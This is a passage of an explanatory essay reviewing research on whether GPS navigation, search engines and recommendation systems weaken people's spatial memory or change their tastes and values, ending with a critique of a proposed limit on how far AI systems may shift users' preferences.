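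Several experiments have tested whether people learn less about a route when a device guides them. In a 2010 study described in Nature, participants drove a route in a simulator with or without GPS, then tried to repeat it from memory. Those who had used GPS did as badly as people who had never travelled the route.

The results are less consistent across studies. Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *GPS use and navigation ability*, reviewed six experiments that compared GPS users with other groups and tested what they knew about the area. GPS users did worse in two experiments, better in two, and no differently in the other two. The comparison groups varied a lot. In one of the experiments where GPS users did better, the other group had asked people for directions, which may not teach much about the layout of a city either.

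Even a clear result would show only that guided people learn less about that route. They might pay less attention because they don't need to, and still learn the next route well if they had to find it themselves. The more worrying possibility is that years of guidance make people worse at learning new places without it.

### Landmarks or learned turns

People can find their way by forming a mental map of where landmarks are in relation to each other, which lets them work out another route when a road is closed. This relies on the hippocampus, a part of the brain that also helps people remember events. People can also learn a series of turns, such as left at the church and right at the bank. This is fine for a daily commute but hard to adapt when something changes. It relies on the caudate nucleus, a region also involved in habits. The two systems are separate enough that damage to either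 one impairs its own kind of learning without impairing the other.

Following turn-by-turn directions is more like repeating a series of learned turns than using a mental map, so regular GPS users may get less practice at forming such maps. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested this in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, using two virtual mazes. Each had paths radiating from a central platform, with landmarks such as mountains and trees in the distance.

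The first maze has 12 paths, shown in neighbouring pairs. Participants learn which path in each pair leads to an object. The researchers then pair each path with its neighbour on the other side. If the object was down the left path of a pair near some pyramids, that path is now on the right of its new pair. Someone who learned "go left when I see the pyramids" now goes the wrong way, while someone who learned where the path lies in relation to the pyramids still finds the object.

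The second maze has eight paths. Participants first collect objects from four of them. Then all eight paths are open, and participants have to find the objects in the other four. Once they can do this without mistakes, the researchers raise a wall that hides the landmarks. People who relied on the landmarks then make more errors than people who counted paths from the starting position. Participants also draw a map of the maze and describe how they solved it.

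### Fifty drivers, and thirteen of them again

Dahmani and Bohbot tested 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove at least four days a week in Montreal, and estimated how many hours each had used GPS in their lives. About three years later, they invited everyone back, which they hadn't planned when the study began. Many of the participants, who were mostly undergraduates, had moved away or couldn't be reached, and only 13 returned.

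The table gives some of the correlations, which can range from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no relationship. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are in brackets. The last column relates hours of GPS use since the first visit to the change in each score, after adjusting for people's original scores and earlier GPS use.

| Measure | Lifetime GPS hours, 50 drivers | GPS hours since first visit, 13 drivers |
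| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct paths, first try after re-pairing | −0.22 [−0.41, −0.01] | 0.05 [−0.60, 0.60] |
| Correct paths, second try | −0.08 [−0.36, 0.15] | −0.68 [−0.91, −0.10] |
| Map drawing | −0.22 [−0.41, −0.02] | −0.52 [−0.79, −0.21] |
| Landmarks noticed | −0.26 [−0.42, −0.09] | −0.57 [−0.95, 0.61] |
| Landmarks used | −0.21 [−0.38, −0.05] | −0.32 [−0.68, −0.05] |
| Use of a mental map, from interviews | −0.20 [−0.38, −0.02] | −0.27 [−0.77, 0.44] |

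Among the 50 drivers, those with more GPS experience noticed fewer landmarks and drew poorer maps, but the correlations were weak. The strongest was −0.26, between GPS experience and the number of landmarks noticed, so GPS experience accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in landmarks noticed. Heavier users didn't take longer to learn either maze.

The correlations in the last column are larger, but they come from only thirteen people. The follow-up included 22 comparisons, counting another set that used changes in GPS reliance, and seven of the intervals exclude zero. Chance alone would produce about one. But several of the seven involve different measures of much the same thing in the same few people. The researchers also used one-tailed intervals, which make it easier for a result in the expected direction to count as significant. For the map-drawing result, a standard two-sided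 formula gives an interval from about −0.85 to 0.12, which includes zero.

The two sets of results don't match very well either. On the first try after the re-pairing, more experienced GPS users did worse in the larger group, but there was no relationship in the follow-up. On the second try, there was a strong relationship in the follow-up but none in the larger group. Dahmani and Bohbot treat the second try as a test of whether people learn from their mistakes, so there could be a good reason for the difference, but with so few people it could easily be chance.

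Dahmani and Bohbot warn against strong conclusions, though they write that the relationship is likely to be causal. The follow-up makes it more plausible that GPS use weakens spatial memory, because it compares people with their earlier selves. But it can't show how large the effect is, and a change in circumstances, such as a tiring new job with a lot of driving, could explain both heavier GPS use and worse scores.

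### Weak associations across many studies

Miola and colleagues reviewed 23 studies and pooled 18 of them in a meta-analysis, a statistical average that gives more weight to more precise studies. People who used GPS more tended to know less about their environment (correlation −0.18, interval −0.28 to −0.08) and to rate their own sense of direction lower (correlation −0.25, interval −0.39 to −0.12). Miola and colleagues judged that 69 per cent of the studies had a moderate or high risk of bias.

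A correlation of −0.18 is roughly what we would see if 59 out of 100 light GPS users had above-average knowledge of their environment, compared with 41 out of 100 heavy users. But we would see the same correlation if GPS had never affected anyone's knowledge, and 59 out of 100 people who were bad at learning places had chosen to use GPS heavily, compared with 41 out of 100 people who were good at learning them.

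For wayfinding, meaning how well people reach their destination, the correlation was 0.07, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.41. Nearly all the wayfinding experiments tested people while they were using GPS, so they measured how useful it is and don't show that people keep their skill after using it. The exception was a study by Fajnerová and colleagues, who tested people before and after they had used GPS, apparently for three months. The GPS users did no worse than a group without aids at choosing efficient paths or estimating directions. Of the studies in the review, this one comes closest to testing whether GPS use erodes skill, but Miola and colleagues rated its risk of bias as high.

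PsyPost's *Playing video games linked to enhanced wayfinding abilities* describes another study that found no link between GPS use and wayfinding. Yavuz and colleagues tested how well people in the United States, mostly young adults, found their way in new places after seeing a map. However, learning a place from a map may not be the ability that GPS users stop practising, and this study also took all its measurements at one point in time.

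Part of the inconsistency may come from treating all GPS use alike. In *How is GPS used?*, Topete, He and colleagues (2024) asked 249 American students how often they used GPS for directions, planning a route, checking time and traffic, and finding places such as petrol stations. The students used it most often to check time and traffic, which doesn't reduce their practice at finding their way.

Sixty-one of the students also learned the positions of eight buildings on a virtual campus, then pointed towards buildings they couldn't see and placed them on a map. Those who felt they needed GPS more tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.34. The correlation with using turn-by-turn directions was −0.23, too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample this small, and the correlations with route planning and checking traffic were almost zero. If GPS harms people's skill, this pattern suggests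 the directions are responsible. But the same pattern would appear if people who were bad at learning places needed directions more.

### Did poor navigators choose GPS?

Topete and colleagues point out that both explanations could be true. People who aren't confident about finding their way may use GPS, get less practice and become less able to navigate without it. In that case, the correlations would reflect some real loss of skill as well as a difference that existed from the start.

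Dahmani and Bohbot tried to rule out the possibility that people used GPS more because they already had a poor sense of direction. If that were so, they argued, people who rated their sense of direction lower should have used GPS for more hours, but the correlation was only 0.07. People who felt more dependent on GPS did rate their sense of direction lower, with a correlation of −0.58, but the researchers adjusted for this in the relevant comparisons.

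However, participants' ratings of their own sense of direction were a poor guide to how they did in the mazes. In the eight-path maze, the ratings were unrelated to performance. In the other maze, people who thought they had a good sense of direction learned faster but made more errors on the second try after the re-pairing. So the ratings can't rule out the possibility that people with poor spatial memory used GPS more. In the follow-up, the interval for the correlation between GPS use and changes in self-rated sense of direction ran from −0.92 to 0.98, which is consistent with almost any correlation.

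Self-ratings are still a reasonable way to check whether a lack of confidence leads to GPS use. People decide whether to switch on the app according to how well they think they can manage alone, and they may not know how well they would do in a maze. In the University of East Anglia study mentioned earlier, *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues, 2025), older drivers who felt worse at orienting themselves relied more on sat-nav, but their scores on memory and orientation tests were unrelated to how often they used it. But poor ability could also lead to heavy use in other ways. A driver who keeps arriving late, for example, may start using an app without concluding that her sense of direction is bad.

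A study by Ishikawa, which Topete and colleagues describe, is somewhat better evidence that GPS use does harm. People who had used in-car navigation more over the years found their way less efficiently and remembered routes less well, even when the study adjusted for their self-rated sense of direction and for spatial abilities such as mentally rotating objects. But the study had only three navigation trials, which makes its measure of ability unreliable, and people may differ in other ways that it didn't adjust for.

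*Does GPS Use Impair Navigation Skills?* (He, Protzko and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 1,065 adults, with results "consistent with the concern" that relying on GPS holds back younger adults' navigation skills. But the survey relied on people's own accounts, and younger adults have had fewer years of driving in which to become confident, so comparing generations doesn't settle whether GPS is responsible.

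A convincing experiment would randomly give some drivers turn-by-turn directions for several months and others only traffic information, then test how well both groups learned an unfamiliar area unaided. If the first group did worse, the researchers could test whether lost skill increases later reliance by offering everyone the full app again and seeing whether those drivers used it more than the others.

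### When the alternative is not making the trip

The driver in the example above stopped finding her own way when she started using the app. But someone who is afraid of getting lost might have stayed at home without the app, and in that case following it on a new trip doesn't take away any practice.

Morrissey and colleagues' study of 895 British drivers aged 65 and over suggests that there may be many such people. GPS users, who made up 82 per cent of the sample, said they drove an average of 6,923 miles a year, compared with 5,475 for the others. Among drivers who scored in the worse half on a test of spatial orientation, 161 GPS users averaged 6,388 miles and 44 non-users 4,994, a difference of 28 per cent.

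Again, the cause could run the other way, since people who drive a lot have more reason to get a sat-nav. GPS users also had more in-car technology of other kinds, such as cruise control and parking assistance, so they may have had newer cars or been more comfortable with gadgets. The University of East Anglia announced that sat-navs help keep older drivers on the roads for longer, but the researchers didn't follow people over time to see when they stopped driving. Among the poor navigators, GPS users drove more miles but not over a significantly wider area, which is a little surprising if GPS gave them the confidence to visit unfamiliar places.

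Even so, GPS plausibly makes some trips possible for people who find navigation difficult. A woman of 75 might become slightly worse at finding her way but see her grandchildren more often than she would have without the app. By her own unchanged preferences, she could be much better off as long as the app works.

Losing navigational skill matters more where the app may fail and a mistake is dangerous. Dahmani and Bohbot mention the Inuit, who traditionally navigate by wind, snowdrifts and stars. In parts of northern Canada, the most direct GPS route may be unsafe, and a traveller who relies too heavily on the device could die if it breaks down. A small loss of skill there can add far more risk to travelling unaided than a large loss would in Austin.

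Results from older drivers may also fail to predict what will happen to younger ones. Morrissey and colleagues suggest that their participants had probably formed their navigation skills before GPS became common in the 2000s. The lack of a link between GPS use and measured ability in this group doesn't show how people fare if they have never had to navigate without GPS.

### Remembering where instead of what

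Search engines may reduce people's practice at remembering in a similar way. The best-known evidence comes from a 2011 paper by the psychologists Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, which reported four experiments and popularised the term "Google effect". In some of the experiments, participants typed trivia statements into a computer. They remembered the statements less well if told that the computer would save them than if told it would erase them. They often remembered which folder a statement was in better than the statement itself.

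This doesn't show that anyone's memory had got worse. Participants who expected to lose the information remembered more of it, so people could evidently try harder when they thought they would need to. Saving that effort is often sensible. If memorising a fact takes a minute and looking it up takes ten seconds, memorising it saves time only if we expect to need it more than six times. The experiments show that people's beliefs about what will stay available affect what they bother to learn. Wegner had already described how couples and colleagues share remembering in much the same way, each relying on the other for certain facts.

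Saving information on a computer can help people remember other information. In an experiment at the University of California, Santa Cruz, students studied a file of words, and some saved it before studying another. Those who had saved the first file remembered more words from the second.

People who leave facts to a computer know less when they can't reach it, as do people who leave routes to GPS. A student who looked everything up may find it harder to take an exam unaided because she has memorised less, even though her ability to memorise is intact. She could reverse this by studying.

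The failed replications mentioned earlier concern a different experiment from the 2011 paper. It tested whether hard trivia questions make people think of the internet and so slow them down when they name the colour of computer-related words. After the first failure, in 2018, Sparrow objected that the researchers had shown each word too often and used outdated terms. The original experiment dated from 2006, and its word list included the search engines Altavista and Lycos. She also said that participants should have had to remember a new six-digit number for every word, instead of one number for a whole series.

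Hesselmann addressed these points in his own replication by using new words, such as "WLAN" and "Spotify", and a new number each time. After hard questions, people took an average of 821 milliseconds to respond to internet words and 825 to other words, so there was no sign of the predicted delay. His results were about five times as likely if the effect didn't exist as if it did. He tested 117 people but analysed only 89, having made an unplanned decision to drop the oldest because the original participants were students.

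These failures are a reason to be more careful with the rest of the 2011 paper, but they don't refute its findings about saved information. A person could rely on a computer to store facts without thinking of Google every time she is stuck.

In *Google effects on memory*, Gong and Yang (2024) combined 35 comparisons from 22 articles, with 30,889 participants. They describe the overall effect as moderate, and they found significant effects in three of the five types of study they examined. One of these was an effect of 0.91 standard deviations (interval 0.23 to 1.59) on how highly people rate their own thinking and memory.

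The overall figure is hard to interpret because the studies measured very different things. One of the studies Gong and Yang give as examples compared reading on a screen with reading on paper, and another tested smartphone-based memory training for older adults. The individual effects ranged from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations. Gong and Yang also left out unpublished studies, which are more likely to have found no effect, and used only a graph to check for the resulting bias. Their analysis doesn't establish that years of searching weaken people's ability to remember.

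Memory researcher Daniel Schacter, who reviewed the subject in 2022, thought there was convincing evidence that technology can affect memory for specific things, such as a route or an object someone has photographed. But he and other researchers interviewed by Nature saw no convincing evidence of broader harm to memory.

### Mistaking search results for one's own knowledge

Searching may also affect how much people think they know. In a study published in 2021, Ward had participants answer trivia questions either with Google or on their own. Those who had used Google were later more confident in their own memory, on average, than those who hadn't. They seemed to take some of the credit for Google's answers.

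Elizabeth Marsh, a memory researcher at Duke University, thinks the layout of search results could be partly responsible. People see a short preview of each page before they open it, and the page feels familiar when they read it, as if they had already known its contents. Researchers don't yet know whether AI-written summaries at the top of the results will make this better or worse.

People who use GPS more tend to rate their sense of direction lower, which is the opposite of the effect search engines have on confidence. One possible reason is that drivers find out quickly when they can't manage alone. Ward discovered how much he depended on his phone as soon as the maps stopped working. But someone who wrongly thinks she could have answered a question without Google may never have to try.

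Overconfidence of this kind could slow the growth of reliance, because people use a tool more when they notice that doing without it has become harder. But it also means the loss of skill does more harm when people discover it. Suppose a student can answer 50 per cent of the questions in an exam but, after weeks of looking things up, believes she can answer 70 per cent. If the pass mark is 60 per cent, she may stop revising and fail. She still wants to pass as much as before, but she has misjudged what she can do without a search engine.

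## Whether tastes and values themselves change

Losing a skill could also change a person's tastes. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) note in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people on average prefer activities they find easier. A driver who has got worse at finding her way may therefore come to dislike it, and might go on disliking it even on roads where she can't get lost. In their framework, preferences also affect behaviour, which in turn affects both skills and preferences, so a small dislike could grow.

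Franklin and colleagues offer this as a starting point for research, not as a finding about drivers. Like Bowles, they define preferences broadly enough to include habits. Harari's claim about authority, however, depends on a change in basic preferences or values.

### Exploring less and worrying more

If navigation apps changed people's tastes, users might become less keen to explore or more uneasy without guidance. In *How anxiety and growth mindset are linked to navigation ability*, He and Hegarty (2020) developed questionnaires about exploring and GPS use and gave them to 123 people, then improved versions to another 150. People with less "spatial anxiety", meaning worry about tasks such as finding the way somewhere new, tended to explore more and rely less on GPS.

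Topete and colleagues used the same kind of questionnaires with their 249 students. The table gives the correlations.

| What students reported about GPS | Spatial anxiety | Tendency to explore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needing it in general | 0.43 | −0.28 |
| Using turn-by-turn directions | 0.34 | −0.20 |
| Looking at the route beforehand | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Finding a service, such as a petrol station | 0.26 | −0.11 |
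| Checking time and traffic | 0.18 | −0.02 |

After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, only the correlation with needing GPS was still significant in the column for exploring. In the column for anxiety, all the correlations but the last were still significant.

These figures don't show that GPS made anyone anxious or incurious. The students answered all the questions at one time, and anxious people have a good reason to use GPS. He and Hegarty's statistical model assumes that anxiety affects how much people explore and use GPS, which in turn affects how well they think they can navigate. The model estimates how strong these links are, but can't prove which way they run.

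The published correlations allow a further check. Students who thought they had a good sense of direction felt less need for GPS (−0.56) and explored more (0.50). To find how GPS and exploring are related among people with the same self-rated sense of direction, we subtract the product of these two correlations from the original one and rescale the result. Here the subtraction gives

−0.28 − (−0.56 × 0.50) = 0

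Among students who rated their sense of direction equally, those who needed GPS more were no less inclined to explore. Adjusting for sense of direction also reduces the correlation between needing GPS and anxiety from 0.43 to about 0.20. This adjustment could hide a real effect if GPS weakened people's sense of direction and this put them off exploring. But in that case GPS would have changed their abilities or confidence before it changed any taste.

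Topete and colleagues also found that students used turn-by-turn directions less in places they knew better, whether they rated their sense of direction as good or poor. Someone who enjoyed guidance for its own sake would have less reason to switch it off on a familiar road.

Anxiety is also hard to classify. A driver may feel anxious without her phone because she expects to get lost. If so, her anxiety depends on a belief, and she should relax once she is convinced that she can't get lost. If she still disliked being without guidance when she knew that nothing could go wrong, that would look more like a change in basic preferences. Reliance on GPS may make younger adults more anxious, as He and colleagues suspect, but their survey of 1,065 adults can't distinguish between these two explanations.

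Some people use GPS to explore. In *Development of a self-report measure of GPS uses*, Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024) asked 365 Italians how often they used it for different purposes, including discovering new places to visit. People who felt dependent on GPS used it more to find their way (correlation 0.33), but not to explore (0.02). In a second study of 200 people, those who used GPS for purposes such as planning, exploring or reading the map reported more pleasure in exploring and more dependence on GPS. People who already loved exploring probably downloaded maps to do more of it, so this isn't evidence that GPS creates a taste for exploring either.

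Many pedestrians still prefer to do some of the navigating themselves. Savino, de Bellis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 222 people for *Evaluating route preview as an alternative to turn-by-turn navigation in pedestrian mobility*, and 44 per cent preferred to see the route on a map without step-by-step instructions. In familiar places, 76 per cent did. When the researchers tested 195 people on real walks, they found no significant difference between the two methods in navigation errors, glances at the phone or memory of the route. Google Maps and Apple Maps steer walkers towards step-by-step guidance, so if people simply came to want what an app offers, fewer of them should prefer the plain map.

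### Speed, patience and privacy

Navigation apps display travel times to the minute, which might make drivers care more about small delays. The Atlanta drivers wanted to save three to five minutes before they changed routes, which is a rough measure of how much time mattered to them. But the researchers asked them only once, so we don't know whether they would have answered differently before they had an app.

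The way researchers ask about preferences also affects the answer. The workshop paper *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) summarises research in which people expressed different preferences depending on whether they chose between options, rated them or put a price on them. Similarly, a driver might care about a two-minute difference in journey time only while she can see it on a screen.

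To test for a lasting change, researchers could randomly give some drivers a navigation app for six months. Before and after, they would ask all the drivers to choose between a pleasant road and a quicker one, stating the travel times the same way to everyone. If drivers with the app were willing to spend ten extra minutes on the pleasant road before the six months but only two afterward, and the other drivers didn't change, the app would have made its users value speed more.

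A similar worry about search is that it makes people impatient. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a system designed for immediate enjoyment might show people more short, stimulating content, which could shorten their attention spans. Their example is hypothetical and concerns recommended content more than search results. People may also leave a slow web page sooner than they once did without having become less patient. Waiting 30 seconds for a page made sense when nothing was faster, but it wastes 25 seconds if another page will give the answer in 5.

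In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people clicked through to websites again once Google's AI summaries disappeared, which suggests that they hadn't lost all patience with reading. But clicks are a poor measure of patience, because they also depend on how useful people expect the page to be. A better test would use a choice whose payoffs fast search doesn't affect, such as $10 today or $12 in a month.

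Even this test needs a comparison group, because preferences can reverse over time without a search engine. People put extra weight on immediate rewards, so someone may prefer $12 in thirteen months to $10 in twelve, then take the $10 when the year is up. Researchers would have to compare people who had used different search tools, at the same point in time and with the same rewards.

Users might also grow less bothered by companies collecting their data. In *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018), the legal scholar Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger argue that technology shapes preferences through a series of steps that each seem too small to be worth resisting. One of their examples is a school that gave children watches to track their physical activity. Frischmann and Selinger worried that the children would grow up accepting constant monitoring of their bodies.

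Growing up with a technology could plausibly change a person's values. A child who has worn a tracking watch for school since she was six may never have thought of privacy as something she could lose. But she may also accept the watch because she thinks nobody looks at the data, or because refusing would mean missing out on a game. We would have good evidence that she cared less about privacy only if she knew what the school collected, could refuse without losing anything, and still saw nothing to object to. Even then, we would need to compare her with children who hadn't worn one.

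The same is true of search. In the Bing experiment, people rated Bing's privacy higher after two weeks of using it, but the researchers didn't ask how much privacy mattered to them. To measure that, they could ask how much people would pay for an otherwise identical search engine that kept no records. If people valued privacy less after a year of being tracked than a randomly chosen comparison group did, and both groups had the same beliefs about how companies used the data, their tastes or values would probably have changed.

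### Ratings that affect what people say they like

Experiments on product and film recommendations come closer to the question because some measure liking directly. Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues altered the ratings a recommendation system displayed and found that people's own ratings moved in the same direction. In later experiments with songs, altered ratings also changed how much people were willing to pay.

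Suppose a viewer would normally give a programme 3 stars. The system says she will give it 4.5, and she gives it 3.5. She may really have enjoyed it more because she expected to. She may also have been unsure how to turn her impression into a number, started from 4.5 and not adjusted far enough, which psychologists call anchoring. Or she may have treated the system's rating as evidence about the programme. If she gives her own impression twice as much weight as the system's, her rating will be

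(2 × 3 + 4.5) / 3 = 3.5

All three explanations predict the same rating, but researchers can separate them. If she is anchoring on the number, the effect should disappear when she only has to choose which of two programmes she would rather watch again. If she is learning from the rating, the effect should disappear when she hears that the system produced the rating at random. Adomavicius and colleagues found that the effect depended on how reliable people thought the system was, which fits learning better than anchoring on any number on the screen.

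Asking people to pay gives them a reason to answer carefully, but someone who has wrongly concluded that a song is good will also pay more for it. Even if a high rating made her enjoy the song more, she might do so only once. A change of taste should last and extend to similar songs without ratings.

Guy Aridor and colleagues ran a field experiment on MovieLens, a film recommendation website, to find out why recommendations lead people to watch films. A recommendation makes people aware of a film and also signals that they will probably like it. The researchers randomly varied which films the site recommended and asked users what they expected of films they hadn't seen. Recommendations increased viewing by more than awareness alone would explain, and they changed users' expectations. This is good evidence that people learned something from the recommendations, or at least thought they had,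 but it doesn't show that they started to want a different kind of film.

In a much larger study, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) modelled the viewing of two million Netflix users in the United States. Most of the researchers worked for Netflix. They compared the chance that someone watches a title Netflix recommends to her with the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. Of the difference, 51.3 per cent arose because the people who got the recommendation were more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 6.8 per cent was the effect that recommending it would have on anyone, and 41.9 per cent arose because recommendations worked better on the people Netflix chose.

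A recommendation roughly triples an average user's chance of watching something. If 1 in 1,000 average users would watch a film without a recommendation, about 3 would watch it with one. The percentages then imply that of every 1,000 people Netflix chose to recommend the film to, about 16 would have watched it anyway and about 30 watch it when it is recommended.

Recommendations nearly double viewing in this example, but people with fixed tastes would respond the same way if they learned about a film that suited them. The model adds to a film's utility when it is recommended, but Zielnicki and colleagues interpret this as a rough way to capture people noticing the film and learning about its quality. They also measured what people watched, not how much they liked it.

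Still, the 51.3 per cent may partly reflect tastes that Netflix helped to form. The model infers each user's current preferences from everything she has watched, and she may have watched some of it because of earlier recommendations. Zielnicki and colleagues say they are more interested in how preferences develop than in Heckman's problem of separating the effects of past choices from lasting differences between people. If five years of recommended thrillers had given someone a taste for thrillers, the model would classify her as likely to watch the next one even without a recommendation.

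### Whether choosing something makes people like it more

Psychologists have long argued that people come to like what they choose. In the standard experiment, people rate several items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate them all again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's to fall. The traditional explanation is that people feel uncomfortable about giving up something good, and reduce the discomfort by persuading themselves they chose well.

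In 2010, the economist Keith Chen and the psychologist Jane Risen pointed out that the same pattern would appear even if nobody's preferences changed, because ratings are imprecise and a choice gives further information about what someone prefers. Suppose a woman rates two films at 5 out of 10, although she likes one at 5.5 and the other at 4.5, and then chooses the one she likes more. If her second ratings are accurate on average, they will average 5.5 for the chosen film and 4.5 for the rejected one. The ratings now differ by one point, although she liked the first film more all along. If she picks the film she prefers only 80 per cent of the time, the average gap is still 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 points.

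This is the same kind of mistake as concluding that an app changes its users because people who used it yesterday are more likely to use it today. Researchers can avoid it by asking a comparison group to rate everything twice before choosing. If a gap of 0.6 appears between the films this group later chooses and those it rejects, the choice can't have caused it. Only a larger gap among people who chose after the first rating and before the second would be evidence that choosing changes preferences.

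Despite the objection, choosing may still have an effect. According to Kanwal and Tran, later research suggests that it can change preferences, mostly when people were unsure of them or hardly cared. This may be partly because people draw conclusions from their own behaviour. Someone who notices that she picked the river road may conclude that she likes rivers. She then has a new belief about her taste, which may or may not be correct.

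This effect is unlikely to give drivers a strong new taste for the roads an app proposes. A driver who defers to the app hasn't chosen the road herself, so she has no need to persuade herself that a road she rejected was worse. But she did choose to use the app, and might come to like it a little more for that reason.

### Discovering a taste or acquiring one

A person who starts to enjoy guided driving may also have discovered a taste she had all along. She couldn't have known she would like having a calm voice guide her around a strange city, because she had never tried it. The model by Della Lena and colleagues suggests that a company could prevent such a discovery by controlling which experiences occur together.

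Suppose a driver expects 3 units of enjoyment from a trip's speed and 1 from its scenery, when each really gives her 2. Her app always proposes routes that are both fast and scenic, so she expects 4 units from each trip and gets 4. Nothing surprises her, and she goes on overvaluing speed. A slow drive along the river would give her 2 units when she expected only 1, and she would start to correct her mistake.

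In Della Lena and colleagues' model, people learn fastest from trying things one at a time. A company can slow this learning without knowing anyone's tastes by offering the combinations that people have already experienced most. The researchers suggest that recommendation systems should sometimes offer unusual combinations instead. If they are right, a platform can keep people wanting the wrong things for years without changing what they would enjoy.

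Like Stigler and Becker's stable tastes, the discovery explanation can fit almost any change in behaviour, but it makes a testable prediction. To test it, researchers could randomly vary how much people use an app, as in the earlier test for a taste for guidance, but then give everyone plenty of experience of both guided and unguided driving before measuring that taste.

If using the app only helps people discover tastes they already have, randomly assigned heavy and light users should end up liking guidance equally, because their underlying tastes are the same on average. If early use creates a taste for guidance, the heavy users should keep liking it more. Researchers would have to let people experience speed, scenery and guidance separately. Otherwise, the difference might persist because one group still hadn't learned what it liked.

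### Values that arise from new problems

Values can change for reasons that have little to do with pleasure. The philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Olya Kudina argue that technology can change values by creating problems that people's existing values don't resolve. They draw on John Dewey, who thought people form goals provisionally while acting and revise them when they see the results.

Location sharing may be an example of technology changing people's values. Before phones could share their location, few couples needed an opinion on whether they should be able to track each other all day. A woman whose partner now asks for this might apply a value she already holds, such as trust, and decide that he shouldn't need to check. Or she might conclude that being unobserved for part of the day matters in itself, which she had never considered. In that case, a navigation feature would have helped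 give her a new value.

Technology can also create values that lead people to rely on it less. People could take pride in driving without sat-nav only once sat-nav existed, and some may have started to care about knowing their own city only when they noticed that they no longer needed to. So even if technology changes values, people won't necessarily come to value whatever it does for them.

People can also keep their values while using something they disapprove of. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) discusses this in the case of social media, where algorithms select posts largely by predicting what people will do. In a simplified formula that Brown quotes, the predicted chance of a "like" has a weight of 1, a comment 3 and a share 10. These signals show what people respond to, but not whether they want to be the kind of person who responds to it. A woman may share angry posts every night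 and wish that she didn't. The algorithm satisfies her immediate desire and frustrates the one she endorses, but her values have not changed.

Brown also thinks that recommendations can help people understand themselves. A lawyer who keeps seeing videos about painting might wonder whether she really wants to be a lawyer. The videos may appear because she lingers over them or because other lawyers her age watched them, and if she doesn't know why, she may draw the wrong conclusion. Brown therefore wants users to be able to control recommendation systems and see why they get each suggestion.

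### When a change becomes manipulation

Even a real change of taste may be harmless or welcome. For example, people take music lessons partly in the hope of enjoying music more. Franklin and colleagues therefore distinguish permissible changes in preferences from manipulation. They consider both what people would like their preferences to be and how people want them to form.

Suppose two drivers lose interest in taking the scenic route home. The first has read about car emissions and decided that driving for pleasure isn't worth the pollution. The second uses an app that hides the scenic route behind four menus, so she stops taking it and eventually stops caring about it. Both might say they are content with their new preference, but the first can explain why she changed, while the second would probably object if she found out how the app had influenced her.

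Franklin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ben Colburn's argument that hidden influence interferes with people's autonomy because they can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preference, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that influence is manipulative if it fails to engage people's capacity for reflective choice. An app isn't objectionable on either view just because it proposes the quickest route. An app that sent drivers past a sponsor's shops while claiming to save them time would be deceiving them, although it might affect only their beliefs, not their preferences.

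People's wishes about their own preferences don't settle every case. Someone may feel vaguely that she ought to enjoy exploring but strongly prefer a quiet trip home. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak wish to have different preferences shouldn't automatically override a strong preference she actually has.

Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how far an AI system may move people's preferences. At each time t, their rule compares a person's expected preferences under the system with what they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. If the distance between the two is Δ(t), the system must satisfy

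Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t

where B limits the total and δ limits the distance at any one time. Suppose a driver's enjoyment of exploring would stay at 6 out of 10 without an app, but falls to 5.9, 5.7 and 5.4 over three months with one. The distances are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, which add up to 1. If B is 1 and δ is 0.5, the app stays within the total but breaks the other limit in the third month.

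The formula doesn't quite do what Kanwal and Tran intend. They describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but it limits the size of the gap, so a system could lower her enjoyment by 0.5 overnight without exceeding it. The total also keeps growing after her preferences have stopped changing, so a permanent shift of 0.1 would reach the total allowed in ten months. And because the rule compares expected preferences, a system that was equally likely to make her love exploring or hate it could appear to have no influence.

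Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the measure of distance and the limits open. For education, they suggest comparing a system with a human tutor rather than with doing nothing. For navigation, the baseline might be a driver with a paper map, one with only road signs, or one whose husband gives directions, and these drivers would probably differ in how much they enjoy exploring. Kanwal and Tran also accept that limiting change can be wrong where existing preferences are harmful, as in addiction, and that systems with little influence may not need such rules.

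Measuring the distance would be even harder. Since nobody can observe preferences directly, Kanwal and Tran suggest that a regulator could compare what people do in a fixed situation. But this comparison would count a driver's preferences as changed even if she had only learned that the back road was quicker.
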